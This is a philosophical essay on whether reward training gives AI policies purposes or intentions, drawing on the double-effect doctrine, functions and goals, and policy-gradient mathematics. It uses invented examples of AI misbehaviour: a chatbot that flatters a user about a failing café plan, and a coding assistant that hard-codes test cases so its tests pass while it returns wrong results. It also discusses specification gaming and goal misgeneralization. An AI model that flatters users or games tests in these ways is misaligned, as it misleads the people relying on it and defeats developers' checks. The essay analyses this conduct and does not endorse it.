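# Whether reward signals carry developers' intentions into trained AI policies

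## What reward training does and what counts as an intention

In reward training, which engineers call reinforcement learning, developers let an AI system produce many answers, give each one a numerical score, and adjust the system so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Most chatbots and coding assistants now in wide use have gone through some form of it. People disagree about whether the scores give the system its purpose or only change it, leaving its aims, if it has any, to be investigated separately.

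Two invented cases show why this matters. In the first, a woman asks a chatbot about her plan to put her savings into a café. Her spreadsheet shows a rent higher than her expected takings, but the chatbot calls the plan bold and well thought out. When her brother pastes in the same spreadsheet and says it is a competitor's, the reply begins with the rent. In the second case, a programmer asks a coding assistant for a function that works out delivery charges, and supplies five sample orders with the correct charges as tests. The assistant writes a function that recognises those five orders and returns their charges. It passes every test but returns a charge of zero for any other order.

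The first case is approval-seeking (sycophancy) and the second is test-gaming. Neither user wanted what they got, and the developers would probably reject both results. Yet neither looks like a random fault, since the praise is tailored to the woman and the code to the tests. Whose intention, if anyone's, do these results express?

### How reward training works

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of writing to predict what comes next. At this stage, called pretraining, the model continues a passage instead of answering a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a Llama 3.1 model that had only been pretrained. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and some calendar trivia.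 Tülu 3, a model that had further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for that further training. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write and judge answers. The researchers first trained the pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked competing answers to another set of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the trained GPT-3 answered 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored these answers, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to raise its scores.

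A reward model of this kind turns comparisons into numbers by a simple formula. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either one. If answer A leads by two points, they should prefer it about 88% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Scores therefore estimate how likely these particular raters are to prefer one answer to another, not how true or useful an answer is.

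The final step then looks for the model $\pi$ that does best on

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before this step, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Developers add the penalty because a model trained only to maximize the score tends to produce badly written answers that still score well.

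Developers often do without human ratings when a computer can check the answer. In the cycle Lambert describes, they sample several answers to each question, adjust the model towards the correct ones, and repeat the process with the same questions. For code, the check is usually a set of tests. In one of his examples, the task is to write a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number, and the tests try it on 0, 1 and 10, where it should return 0, 1 and 55. The reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise.

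*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on such training, recommends program-checked rewards wherever the task allows them. A program returns the same score every time, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors the policy can exploit. But a policy can exploit tests too, because a test suite covers only a fraction of the possible inputs, as *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out. For example, a function that returns 55 when given 10, and otherwise returns its input, passes all three Fibonacci tests. It is wrong for 2 and almost every larger number, but it earns the same reward of 1 as a correct solution.

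The *policy* is the trained system viewed as a rule that turns situations into actions or answers. Strictly, it assigns probabilities to possible outputs, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The *reward function* is the rule that scores behaviour during training, and the *reward signal* is the stream of scores it produces. The *grader* applies the reward function in practice. It can be a person, a set of tests, or a model that imitates human ratings, and combinations of these are common. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the grader is a language model that marks each criterion on a checklist as met or not met, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks.

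Lambert uses a toy example to distinguish the reward function from the policy. A thermostat gets a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and by trial and error it learns a rule for switching the heater on and off. The reward function assigns the points, and the policy is the switching rule, which keeps working after the points stop.

### What developers want, what they score, what the policy learns

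"The objective" of an AI system can mean what the developer wants, what the reward function scores, or what the trained policy is disposed to bring about. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls these the ideal, design and revealed objectives, and describes them as wishes, blueprint and behaviour. A LessWrong post, *two notions of a goal*, makes a related distinction between a goal as the measure of success in training and a goal as the state an agent is trying to reach.

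The reward developers specify can easily differ from what they want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare the result to a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies someone else's, when the teacher wanted the student to learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on language models' answers made the models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering correctly.

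An agent's behaviour can also differ from what its designers intended even when the reward is scored correctly. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, a second bot was often present and visited the spheres correctly, so following it led to reward, although the reward function never rewarded following itself. When the researchers swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its past rewards. It still steered round obstacles as ably as before, whereas it got stuck in one spot when the researchers turned its view upside down in a separate test.

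The field calls the first gap a failure of outer alignment and the second a failure of inner alignment, terms that *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) set out. In practice it can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. Asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues at first suspected that the model had seen mostly harmless questions in training and had learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be a failure of inner alignment. But the contractors had been told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so they might well have rated the advice highly, which would make it a failure of outer alignment. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such questions, but the matter was left unresolved.

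The café case has the same ambiguity. Raters may have preferred praise to criticism, or they may have rewarded encouragement only where it was deserved and the policy still learned to encourage everybody. The woman reads the same reply either way, but the developers' role in it differs.

Developers' intentions also depend on who counts as the developer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in general. What a company's managers want, what its researchers write in the instructions and what a contractor chooses are three different things.

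### Ends, means and foreseen side effects

To ask whose intention lies behind a result, we need an account of what an intention covers. Moral philosophers have long used the doctrine of double effect to distinguish what an agent intends, which includes both its ends and its means, from the side effects it only foresees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who held that an act of self-defense may have two effects, saving one's own life and killing the attacker, and that the defender may intend only the first. In general, the doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end.

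The usual illustration compares two bombers. The terror bomber aims to kill civilians to break the enemy's will. The tactical bomber aims at a military target and knows that civilians nearby will die. Even if the number of deaths is the same and equally certain, only the terror bomber intends them. If the town turned out to be empty, the terror bomber's plan would have failed, while the tactical bomber's would have gone better than he hoped.

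Many people judge the terror bomber more harshly for this reason, but it is easy to misuse the doctrine to excuse either bomber. The terror bomber may hate what he does and wish for another way to end the war, but a harm that someone causes regretfully, for a good end, can still be part of the means, as an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes explicit. The tactical bomber remains answerable for the deaths even if he only foresaw them. The harm has to be in proportion to the good, and he has to keep it as small as he can, even (on Michael Walzer's influential addition) at some extra risk or hardship to himself.

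Some critics, including T. M. Scanlon, deny that intention determines whether an act is permissible, but they accept that it can show what went wrong in the agent's reasoning. That second role is more useful here. A company reasons badly if it rewards flattery because flattered customers come back. It is at fault in a different way if it expects its rating scheme to produce some flattery and goes ahead without trying to reduce it. A company that never considered flattery may be negligent, but it neither intended nor foresaw the result.

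Two difficulties from this literature also apply to reward training. The first, which philosophers call the problem of closeness, is that some effects are so closely tied to the chosen means that calling them side effects seems artificial. It is debatable whether flattery is that close to "answers people like". The second is bias in the person judging. Joshua Knobe's experiments found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower seems to have intended the workman's death, while someone who does the same to save five people seems only to have foreseen it. Readers who dislike AI companies or fear AI systems are likely to have the same bias.

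### Having a function, a goal or an intention

The doctrine of double effect was made for people and assumes an agent who has ends and chooses means. A trained policy may have less than that but more than a stone has. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from things that can succeed or fail by some standard. A heart that stops pumping has failed, because natural selection kept hearts that pumped blood, whereas a glacier cannot fail because there is nothing it is supposed to do. A heart is not an agent and pursues nothing, but it has a *function*, which is what a thing is for. A function can come from selection, as here, or from a designer's intention, as with a thermostat.

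A bird pecks at a red pellet, the pellet tastes good, and from then on the sight of red pellets sets off pecking because of what pecking led to before. Butlin uses this example to illustrate the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of agency, in which learning makes behaviour count as action. On this kind of account, we can say the bird has a *goal*, getting the pellets, without supposing that it reflects on anything. A person who plans to empty the feeder before the neighbour's birds arrive has an *intention*. She has an end and has chosen a means, and she may foresee that the neighbour will be annoyed. It makes sense to ask whether she meant to annoy him, which nobody would ask about the bird.

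Butlin argues that reinforcement learning can produce goals in machines because the system learns to take actions that are rewarded only later. On his account, a program that learns a video game this way is an agent, unlike an image classifier trained on labelled pictures. Chatbots are harder to classify because, in the standard training on human ratings that Lambert describes, the whole answer counts as a single action and doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The policy therefore has no later reward to work towards. A coding assistant that runs its program, reads the error message and tries again is closer to Butlin's game player, so gaming tests may be a better candidate for a goal than behaviour a chatbot learns from ratings.

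Researchers also use "goal" more loosely. For Shah and colleagues, a policy has a goal in some setting if it does a certain task well there, even if it has no desire for the goal or inner representation of it. The sphere-visiting agent had the goal of following its partner in this sense, but that doesn't show it intended to.

### Two views and three answers

According to the purpose view, the reward function determines what the trained policy is for, so we can learn the purpose behind the policy's behaviour by looking at what the developers chose to reward.

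In the shaping view, reward changes what a policy learns but is not a description of the policy's goal, so anyone who wants to know the policy's aims has to study the policy itself.

Both views allow three answers to the question of whose intention lies behind the café reply and the delivery code. It may be the developers', if they wanted such behaviour as an end or used it as a means. It may be the system's, if the policy aims at approval or at passing tests. Or it may be neither's, because the developers did not intend the behaviour and the policy does not intend anything. The purpose view favours the first answer and the shaping view the second, but neither view settles the question. Someone who holds that the policy's function is to win approval can still deny that anybody meant it to flatter, because a function is not yet an intention. Someone who looks for aims inside the policy may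 find only habits. Even if neither the developers nor the system intended the behaviour, the developers can be at fault for it if they foresaw it or should have foreseen it.

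## The view that the reward function fixes what a policy is for

People who hold the purpose view make claims of different strengths. The weakest is that developers use a reward function to state the task they want done. A stronger claim is that reward gives the trained policy a function or a goal of its own. The strongest is that the policy will want reward itself. The weaker claims can be true without the stronger ones. For example, a teacher can set out exactly what counts as a good essay without making any pupil want to write good essays or get high marks.

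### Reward as a statement of the task

The weakest claim comes from the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018). Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes an agent that acts in steps and receives a number, the reward, after each one. The agent's task is to make the total reward as large as possible. For a robot in a maze, the reward might be −1 for every step before it gets out. Escaping in 12 steps earns −12 and escaping in 30 earns −30, so the quickest escape earns the highest total, and the designer never has to describe the route.

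Sutton and Barto call the reward signal "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved", and they warn designers not to use it to teach the agent how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should earn reward only for winning. If the designer also rewards it for taking pieces, it may learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. On this view, when an agent games its reward, the designer is at fault for communicating the goal badly.

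They also treat the calculation of reward as part of the environment, even when it happens inside a robot's own body, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. On this view, the goal belongs to the problem that the designer sets, so nobody has to look inside the policy to find it.

This practice rests on a general claim, the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can understand everything we mean by goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes a different claim that readers easily confuse with it, which is that maximizing even a simple reward can require many abilities. A squirrel that only minimizes its hunger needs to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. An agent that earned a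 point for each round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a pebble-collecting company.

If Silver and colleagues are right, many different rewards would produce much the same abilities, so a system's competence would be poor evidence of its purpose. They explicitly leave aside the nature of the agent and discuss only the problem it has to solve. Despite its title, "Reward Is Enough" gives little support to the idea that trained systems want reward.

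### Tasks that no reward can express

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied to Silver and his co-authors that a single-number reward is too little. Abel, Dabney and colleagues state the worry more exactly in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent who does whatever earns the most reward. Alice has to turn her task into a reward function. In a summary for general readers, DeepMind (2021) asked whether there is always a reward function that can convey the task to Bob.

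The reward functions in this study are *Markov*, which means that the score for an action depends on the present situation, the action and the situation that follows, and on nothing earlier. With that restriction the answer is no. One of the paper's counterexamples has the same structure as the following household case. A robot cleans the kitchen and then the hall, and in each room it can either sweep or mop. Alice wants it to sweep one room and mop the other, and she doesn't mind which. Let $k_s$ and $k_m$ be the rewards for sweeping and mopping the kitchen, and $h_s$ and $h_m$ those for the hall. The two plans she accepts earn $k_s + h_m$ and $k_m + h_s$. The two she rejects earn $k_s + h_s$ and $k_m + h_m$. But

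$$(k_s + h_m) + (k_m + h_s) = (k_s + h_s) + (k_m + h_m)$$

so the acceptable plans cannot both beat both of the others, whatever numbers she picks. A reward function can single out any one behaviour. The trouble starts when Alice would be happy with several and they have to hang together in a certain way.

She can reward mopping the hall after sweeping the kitchen if the robot's description of its situation includes what it did in the kitchen, though a full history soon becomes too large to learn from. Abel and colleagues see their result as a way to spot descriptions that leave out something the task needs. They provide an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. They also drew random tasks in very small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward function, and the share of such tasks grew as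 the acceptable behaviours became less alike. For chatbots, the restriction matters less than it might seem, because a grader usually sees the whole answer before scoring it.

A deeper limit is that a reward function can express only some purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out exactly what a person's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) explain in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the preferences must satisfy five axioms. Four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and the fifth concerns time. One of the four, completeness, requires a person to be able to compare any two outcomes. Someone who cannot compare a walk on the beach with a good breakfast fails it. Another, independence, rules out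 giving extra weight to certainty, as many people do in the choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised.

The café reply shows where completeness is a problem. A developer may want her chatbot to be both honest and kind without having decided how much kindness would justify a given loss of honesty. A single score imposes an exchange rate between the two. She could answer that raters have to prefer one reply or the other, so their choices will imply a rate whether or not anybody has thought about it. That seems right as engineering, but it means the score creates part of her purpose instead of conveying it.

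All of this concerns what developers can put into a reward function. Establishing whether its contents then become the policy's goal requires a separate argument about learning.

### How learning could give a policy a goal

Butlin offers a careful version of this view. It starts from the selected-effects theory in philosophy of biology, which says that the function of an organism's part is to do whatever it was selected for. Hearts make a thumping sound as well as pumping blood, but they were not selected for the sound, so a silent heart that pumped well would not be defective.

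Butlin then argues that learning from feedback is enough like natural selection to create functions too. Both involve a system whose features can last or change, either a population with its traits or a network with its weights, the internal numbers that determine what it does. The environment supplies inputs, the system responds, and the results determine which features last. For a coding assistant, the inputs are programming problems, the responses are programs and the feedback is the reward. If training strengthened a habit of checking for empty inputs because programs with the check passed more tests, then the habit has a function in the same sense as the heart, and what it did explains why it is there.

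Having a function is different from having a goal. Butlin starts from Dretske's account of a bird and red pellets. Some state of the bird's visual system occurs when a red pellet is in view, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly *because* the state goes with red pellets. For Dretske, the state then amounts to a simple belief that a pellet is there, and the pecking is an action because the belief governs it.

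Butlin objects that an image classifier passes the same test. AlexNet, a network from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After training, some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the answer "panda", and training established that causal link because of the correlation. So AlexNet should be an agent, yet it seems to pursue nothing. It can fail at its function, as when it labels a panda a bear, but a heart can also fail at its function without being an agent.

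According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks a learning process sensitive to *instrumental value*, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its feedback is the correct label for the picture it has just seen. In reinforcement learning, an action changes the next situation, and the reward for it may come only after several more actions.

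Butlin's main example is DQN, a program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. It estimates, for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, how much reward will follow, and calls on these estimates, written $Q(s,a)$, to choose its moves. After each move it corrects the estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward the program has just received, $Q(s',a')$ is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later reward count for slightly less. Suppose that in a game the program can either pick up a coin, which gives 1 point and ends the round, or fetch a key, which gives nothing but opens a door worth 10 points. All estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the program corrects its estimate by half the error each time. The first time it opens the door, the error is 10, so the estimate for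 opening the door rises to 5. The next time it fetches the key, the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$, so the estimate for fetching the key rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so from then on the program chooses the key, even though fetching it has never earned a point.

To explain that choice, we have to mention the whole round of play and what the program as a whole gets from it, so Butlin ascribes a goal to the whole system here, whereas a function can belong to a part. This remains true if developers stop training and freeze the policy, because the policy's past learning still explains what it does. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he adds that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

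But Butlin adds a caveat that weakens the claim considerably. Having a goal in his sense means only that there is a standard, greater reward over an episode, by which the system's actions count as successes or failures. The system need not hold the goal in mind, as a person does when she acts. Nor must it show what psychologists call goal-directed behaviour, which they contrast with habit, so a policy made up entirely of habits could have a goal in this sense.

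### Language models and the trouble with histories

Butlin denies that a language model trained only to predict text is an agent. During pretraining, the model's guess at the next word has no effect on the text it receives afterwards, so the model cannot learn to choose one word for the sake of later ones. When people use such a model to write whole pages, each word it produces does become part of the input for the next, but training never scored the model on how well an early word served a later one.

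Pretraining supplies most of a chatbot's knowledge of language and much of its behaviour, and the developers' reward function plays no part in pretraining, so it does not fix the purpose of everything a chatbot does. At most, it fixes the purpose of what reward training added or preserved.

Whether reward training turns a chatbot into an agent in Butlin's sense depends on what we count as an action. If the whole answer is one action, as in Lambert's description, the training resembles a bandit problem, in which a system learns which choice earns the most reward and its choices don't affect what it faces next. Butlin says that such systems are generally not agents. If each word is an action, the chatbot would count as an agent, because each word alters the input for the next one and the score comes at the end. The second description seems more accurate, because training favours openings that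 lead to high-scoring endings. A chatbot may therefore have a goal that extends to the end of its answer, but standard training does not similarly favour answers that steer the user's next message.

Accounts that derive functions from history also face an objection from Christopher Boorse. The philosopher Larry Wright had proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why it is there. Boorse replied with the example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the escaping gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it. Wright's formula implies that the leak's function is to poison repairers, which is absurd.

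Nicholas Shea, whose answer Butlin adopts, allows functions to arise in several ways. Natural selection creates them, and so does learning from feedback. Helping something to persist creates them only if that thing is an organism, which rules out the hose. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that reliably bring about a result across changing circumstances, often with the help of internal representations, so the list is not just a way to exclude an awkward case. No process ever compared the leak with other leaks or adjusted it to poison more efficiently, whereas reward training compares answers and adjusts the policy thousands of times. Reward training should therefore create functions in software if anything does.

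However, the restriction doesn't help much with accidents during training. Suppose that the answers raters liked best also happened to contain more bullet points. The habit of using bullet points may have survived because raters liked them, or it may have come along with better content. The finished policy uses bullet points either way, but the habit is *for* pleasing raters only in the first case.

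A harder problem is that two policies with different histories can behave identically. Butlin considers a system trained by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement learner does, and concludes that only the original is an agent. Developers often do something similar when they train small models to imitate the answers of larger ones. If the larger model flatters café owners because flattery earned reward, the small one will flatter them too, yet on Butlin's account only the larger one could have approval as its goal. He can reply that agency concerns why a system does what it does, and that the two models do the same thing for different reasons. That is a fair defence of the theory as an account of where standards of success come from, but it doesn't help anyone predict the small model's next answer.

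### Does a policy malfunction when it games its reward?

Reward training involves two sources of purpose, the developers' intention and selection. These usually give a policy the same purpose, but they differ when the policy earns reward in a way the developers didn't want. The view then has two versions, one that bases the policy's purpose on intention and one that bases it on selection.

A breeder might want sturdy working dogs but keep the puppies that win ribbons at shows. After some generations he would have beautiful dogs that can't run. They would be failures by the standard of what he wanted, but their looks would be serving their purpose if purpose is judged by what kept the line going, even though he never set out to breed for looks.

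The coding assistant that returned the delivery charges for five sample orders is in the same position. If the developers' intention fixes its function, the assistant is for writing programs that work, and it malfunctioned. But if selection history fixes its function, and similar shortcuts passed the tests and earned full reward during training, then the assistant did what it is for, even though nobody intended that.

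Selection history excuses an unwanted behaviour only if that behaviour actually earned reward. If raters approved of encouragement only when a plan deserved it, then a policy that praises a plan for a hopeless café fails by the standard used in selection as well as by the developers' own. The sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues also fails by both standards, because following a misleading partner earned it negative reward. The claim that a flattering or cheating policy is "only doing what it was trained to do" therefore depends on the training record, and may be wrong.

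Designers' intentions come in layers. The developers wanted working code, and as a means to it they wanted a policy that scored well on tests. Butlin points out that a learning process is a product of evolution or design and has its own function. A training procedure that raises scores is therefore working properly even when the policy it produces writes bad code. Silver and colleagues likewise remark that an agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal it serves.

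The two standards suit different purposes. A customer who paid for working code can reasonably complain of a malfunction, however the assistant was trained. An engineer who wants to stop the behaviour from coming back needs to know what training rewarded.

The reward function fixes what a policy is for only if a policy's purpose comes from selection. If the purpose comes from the designers' intentions, the reward function is just evidence of those intentions, and sometimes misleading evidence. The purpose view therefore needs the selection account, which allows a policy to have functions that nobody intended. This weakens the inference that developers who chose the reward also meant the result. They may have meant it, but to show that, we would have to look at what they knew and wanted.

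### Intending without planning

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that the intention can instead belong to the policy, even in a *model-free* agent. Such an agent learns by trial and error and has no internal model with which to predict what its actions will cause. After training, it looks up an action for its current situation. Ashton and Franklin compare this to Daniel Kahneman's System 1, the fast and intuitive side of human thought, and draw on philosophers who hold that habitual acts can be intentional. For example, a driver changing gear on the way home does so intentionally, even though she doesn't deliberate about it.

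Part of their concern is legal. The law defines some wrongs, deception among them, by what the wrongdoer intended, so a court that refused to recognize intent in an algorithm could not apply those laws to it. They borrow a definition from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, on which a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if three things are true:

- she wants the result;
- she believes that the act might bring it about;
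- she acts because of that belief.

Ashton and Franklin find a counterpart to each in the model-free agent. If the agent earns reward directly for a result, we can plausibly say it desires that result. In training, actions that made the result more likely became more frequent, which partly serves the function of a belief. And the agent acts as it does because that experience formed its policy.

Ashton and Franklin concede that "belief" may be a stretch for a system that cannot foresee anything. So they also consider another of Duff's tests, on which people intend an effect if they would consider the action a failure without it. Some agents learn a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come, and they suggest that we could look there for something like disappointment. Intention would also extend to means, so a recommender system built to maximize engagement might intend to change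 its users' preferences if it could not achieve that engagement otherwise. An outside observer would have to work out this causal chain, since the agent has no model for doing so.

The doubtful step is attributing a desire to the agent. Ashton and Franklin hold that reinforcement learning agents have aims because they "necessarily have a reward function". But the reward function normally belongs to the training set-up, and Sutton and Barto deliberately place it outside the agent. In Lambert's thermostat example, the rule keeps switching the heater after the rewards stop. It is therefore unclear in what sense a finished policy still has the reward function that was used to score it.

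They answer that we can call a model-free agent intentional only if we consider its policy together with the environment that trained it. This makes sense as a rule of evidence, because the training environment shows which results the policy's habits depended on, and an observer has little other evidence. But it also means that the intention belongs to the policy and its history together, rather than to the policy alone, and developers chose much of that history. If a coding assistant aims at passing tests only in light of the tests and scores that its developers supplied, the intention is hardly the assistant's own in the way that the driver's intention is hers.

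### Wanting reward itself

None of these arguments implies that a policy wants reward. Ashton and Franklin's agent desires the result that earns reward, and Dretske's bird wants pellets. In Butlin's theory, greater reward is the standard of success, but a standard can apply to a system that doesn't represent it, such as a heart.

Sutton and Barto's textbook suggests the stronger reading when it describes a reinforcement learning agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives", a passage that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan quote. This is close to literally true of some programs. DQN estimates the future reward for each available move and takes the move with the highest estimate. R-Max, another algorithm that Butlin discusses, keeps a table of expected rewards for each situation and searches ahead for the sequence of actions with the largest total. If the table showed a high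 reward for standing in a corner, R-Max would head for the corner, whatever its designer intended.

A finished chatbot turns the text so far into probabilities for the next word, and nothing in the standard procedure requires it to look up a score. It may have learned to predict what graders like and aim for that, or it may have learned habits that graders happened to like. Either would have earned high scores in training. Alex Turner's case for the shaping view relies on this difference between what reward strengthens and what a policy pursues. Only experiments on trained models can show which kind of policy a training run produced.

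## The view that reward only shapes what a policy learns

The shaping view rests partly on how language models are trained. Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods rather than algorithms like DQN. Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters directly and don't require the policy to estimate reward.

### The update rule

Lambert reduces these methods to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

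- $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, or weights, and $\Delta\theta$ for the change that training makes to them.
- $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$. For a chatbot, this is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far.
- $a_t$ is the action the policy took there, such as writing the next word or the whole answer.
- $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to that action.
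- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the logarithm of that probability rises as the parameter increases. Together the entries give a direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more likely.
- $\Psi_t$ is a single number, computed from the reward, that measures how good the outcome was.

Reward enters the policy gradient only through $\Psi_t$, the weight on the gradient of each action's log-probability. A positive $\Psi_t$ makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and doubling $\Psi_t$ doubles the size of the step.

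Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early version, which he named REINFORCE:

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,e$$

Here $w$ is one parameter, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a baseline (often an average of past rewards) and $e$ is the parameter's entry in the list described above.

Suppose the chatbot had only two possible replies to the woman with the café, praise and a warning about the rent, with one parameter for each. Both parameters start at 0, so the replies are equally likely. The chatbot praises the plan, and a rater gives the reply 3 points when the baseline is 2. Here $e$ is 0.5 for the praise parameter and −0.5 for the warning parameter. With a learning rate of 1, the parameters move to 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of praise rises from 50% to about 73%. If the rater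 had given 1 point, the parameters would have moved to −0.5 and 0.5, and the probability of praise would have fallen to about 27%.

The chatbot is now only more inclined to praise. Neither parameter contains the fact that a rater liked the praise, or that raters exist.

A little calculus explains why such steps raise the average reward. For a single choice, the average is the sum of each action's probability times its reward, and its gradient is

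$$\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,r(a) \;=\; \sum_a r(a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) \;=\; \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,r(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

The reward $r(a)$ doesn't depend on the parameters, so it remains a multiplier. The last expression is an average over the actions the policy takes, so developers can estimate it by sampling answers and scoring them. They don't need a formula for the reward, since a person can supply it by pressing a button.

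Williams proved that the average REINFORCE step never points towards lower expected reward. He also described the learning system's objective as searching all possible weights for those with the highest expected reward. So training does maximize reward in one sense. But the training algorithm does the searching, over possible policies, and the policy it finds need not be searching for anything itself.

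### What the score leaves behind

*Models Don't "Get Reward"*, an online essay, argues that the standard training procedure never gives the model anything. Developers collect a batch of the model's behaviour, score it, and use the scores to change the parameters before the next batch. The essay therefore rejects the common comparison to teaching a dog to sit, in which the dog learns to sit in order to get biscuits. Its alternative is to ask 100 dogs to sit, breed from those that do, kill the rest, and repeat this with each generation. Eventually every dog sits on command, without any dog having been given a biscuit.

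The breeding story exaggerates the difference in one respect, since training gradually adjusts a single network instead of discarding failures. But it gets the order of events right, because in standard chatbot training the score comes after the answer, and the chatbot isn't shown it.

A single score also covers everything in an answer. Suppose a 300-word reply contains a greeting, a correct sum and a compliment, and the rater scores it highly because of the sum. Several of the algorithms Lambert describes apply the same multiplier to every word, so the greeting and the compliment become more likely too. Over many samples, the effects of features unrelated to the score should tend to cancel out, but the effects of features that regularly accompany high scores will not. PPO, a common alternative, trains a second network to estimate word by word how well the answer is going. That network predicts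 reward, but it is used for training, and the finished chatbot can run without it.

The result of training depends on the starting model as well as on the score. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) lists a base model, a reward function and a set of prompts as the three ingredients. To study the base model separately, the researchers trained some models in advance to produce a particular quotation 20% of the time, and trained others so that they almost never produced it. This difference should matter because, under the update rule, an answer that never occurs earns no score, so training cannot strengthen it directly.

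The same point applies to a failure described in *What Broke & Why*. A model is rewarded for putting its answer in a box and for getting it right, but the problems are too hard for it. Soon it boxes nearly every answer, while accuracy stays close to zero. The book describes the model as chasing the reward within its reach. We could also say that training reinforced the boxed answers the model produced, but had hardly any correct answers to reinforce. Both descriptions fit the results, but only the book's suggests that the model was seeking reward.

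### Optimized for something, or optimizing for it

In the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors drew the underlying distinction between a system's purpose, which is what it is optimized to do, and its goal, which is what it optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap has a purpose because a designer looked for a shape that would keep water in a bottle, but it has no goal. They call a system an "optimizer" only if it searches through options for ones that score well by a standard represented inside it.

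Evolution has produced organisms that mostly run on inherited responses, such as plants, and organisms that make plans, such as people. But people plan for their own ends, and some decide not to have children, even though evolution selected their ancestors for reproducing.

On this account, the purpose view is partly right, because every trained policy has a purpose in this sense, which comes from whatever training selected for. Whether the policy also has a goal depends on how it works inside, since the reward function, as in the thermostat example, plays no direct part after training.

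*Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay from the same year by another member of the group, illustrates this with an agent rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze. All the exits in training are red doors. The developers then stop training and move the agent to mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. The agent may still find the exits, or it may become confused and walk into walls. It may also go expertly to the red objects, and then it seems to have a goal, although nobody rewarded it for finding red things as such.

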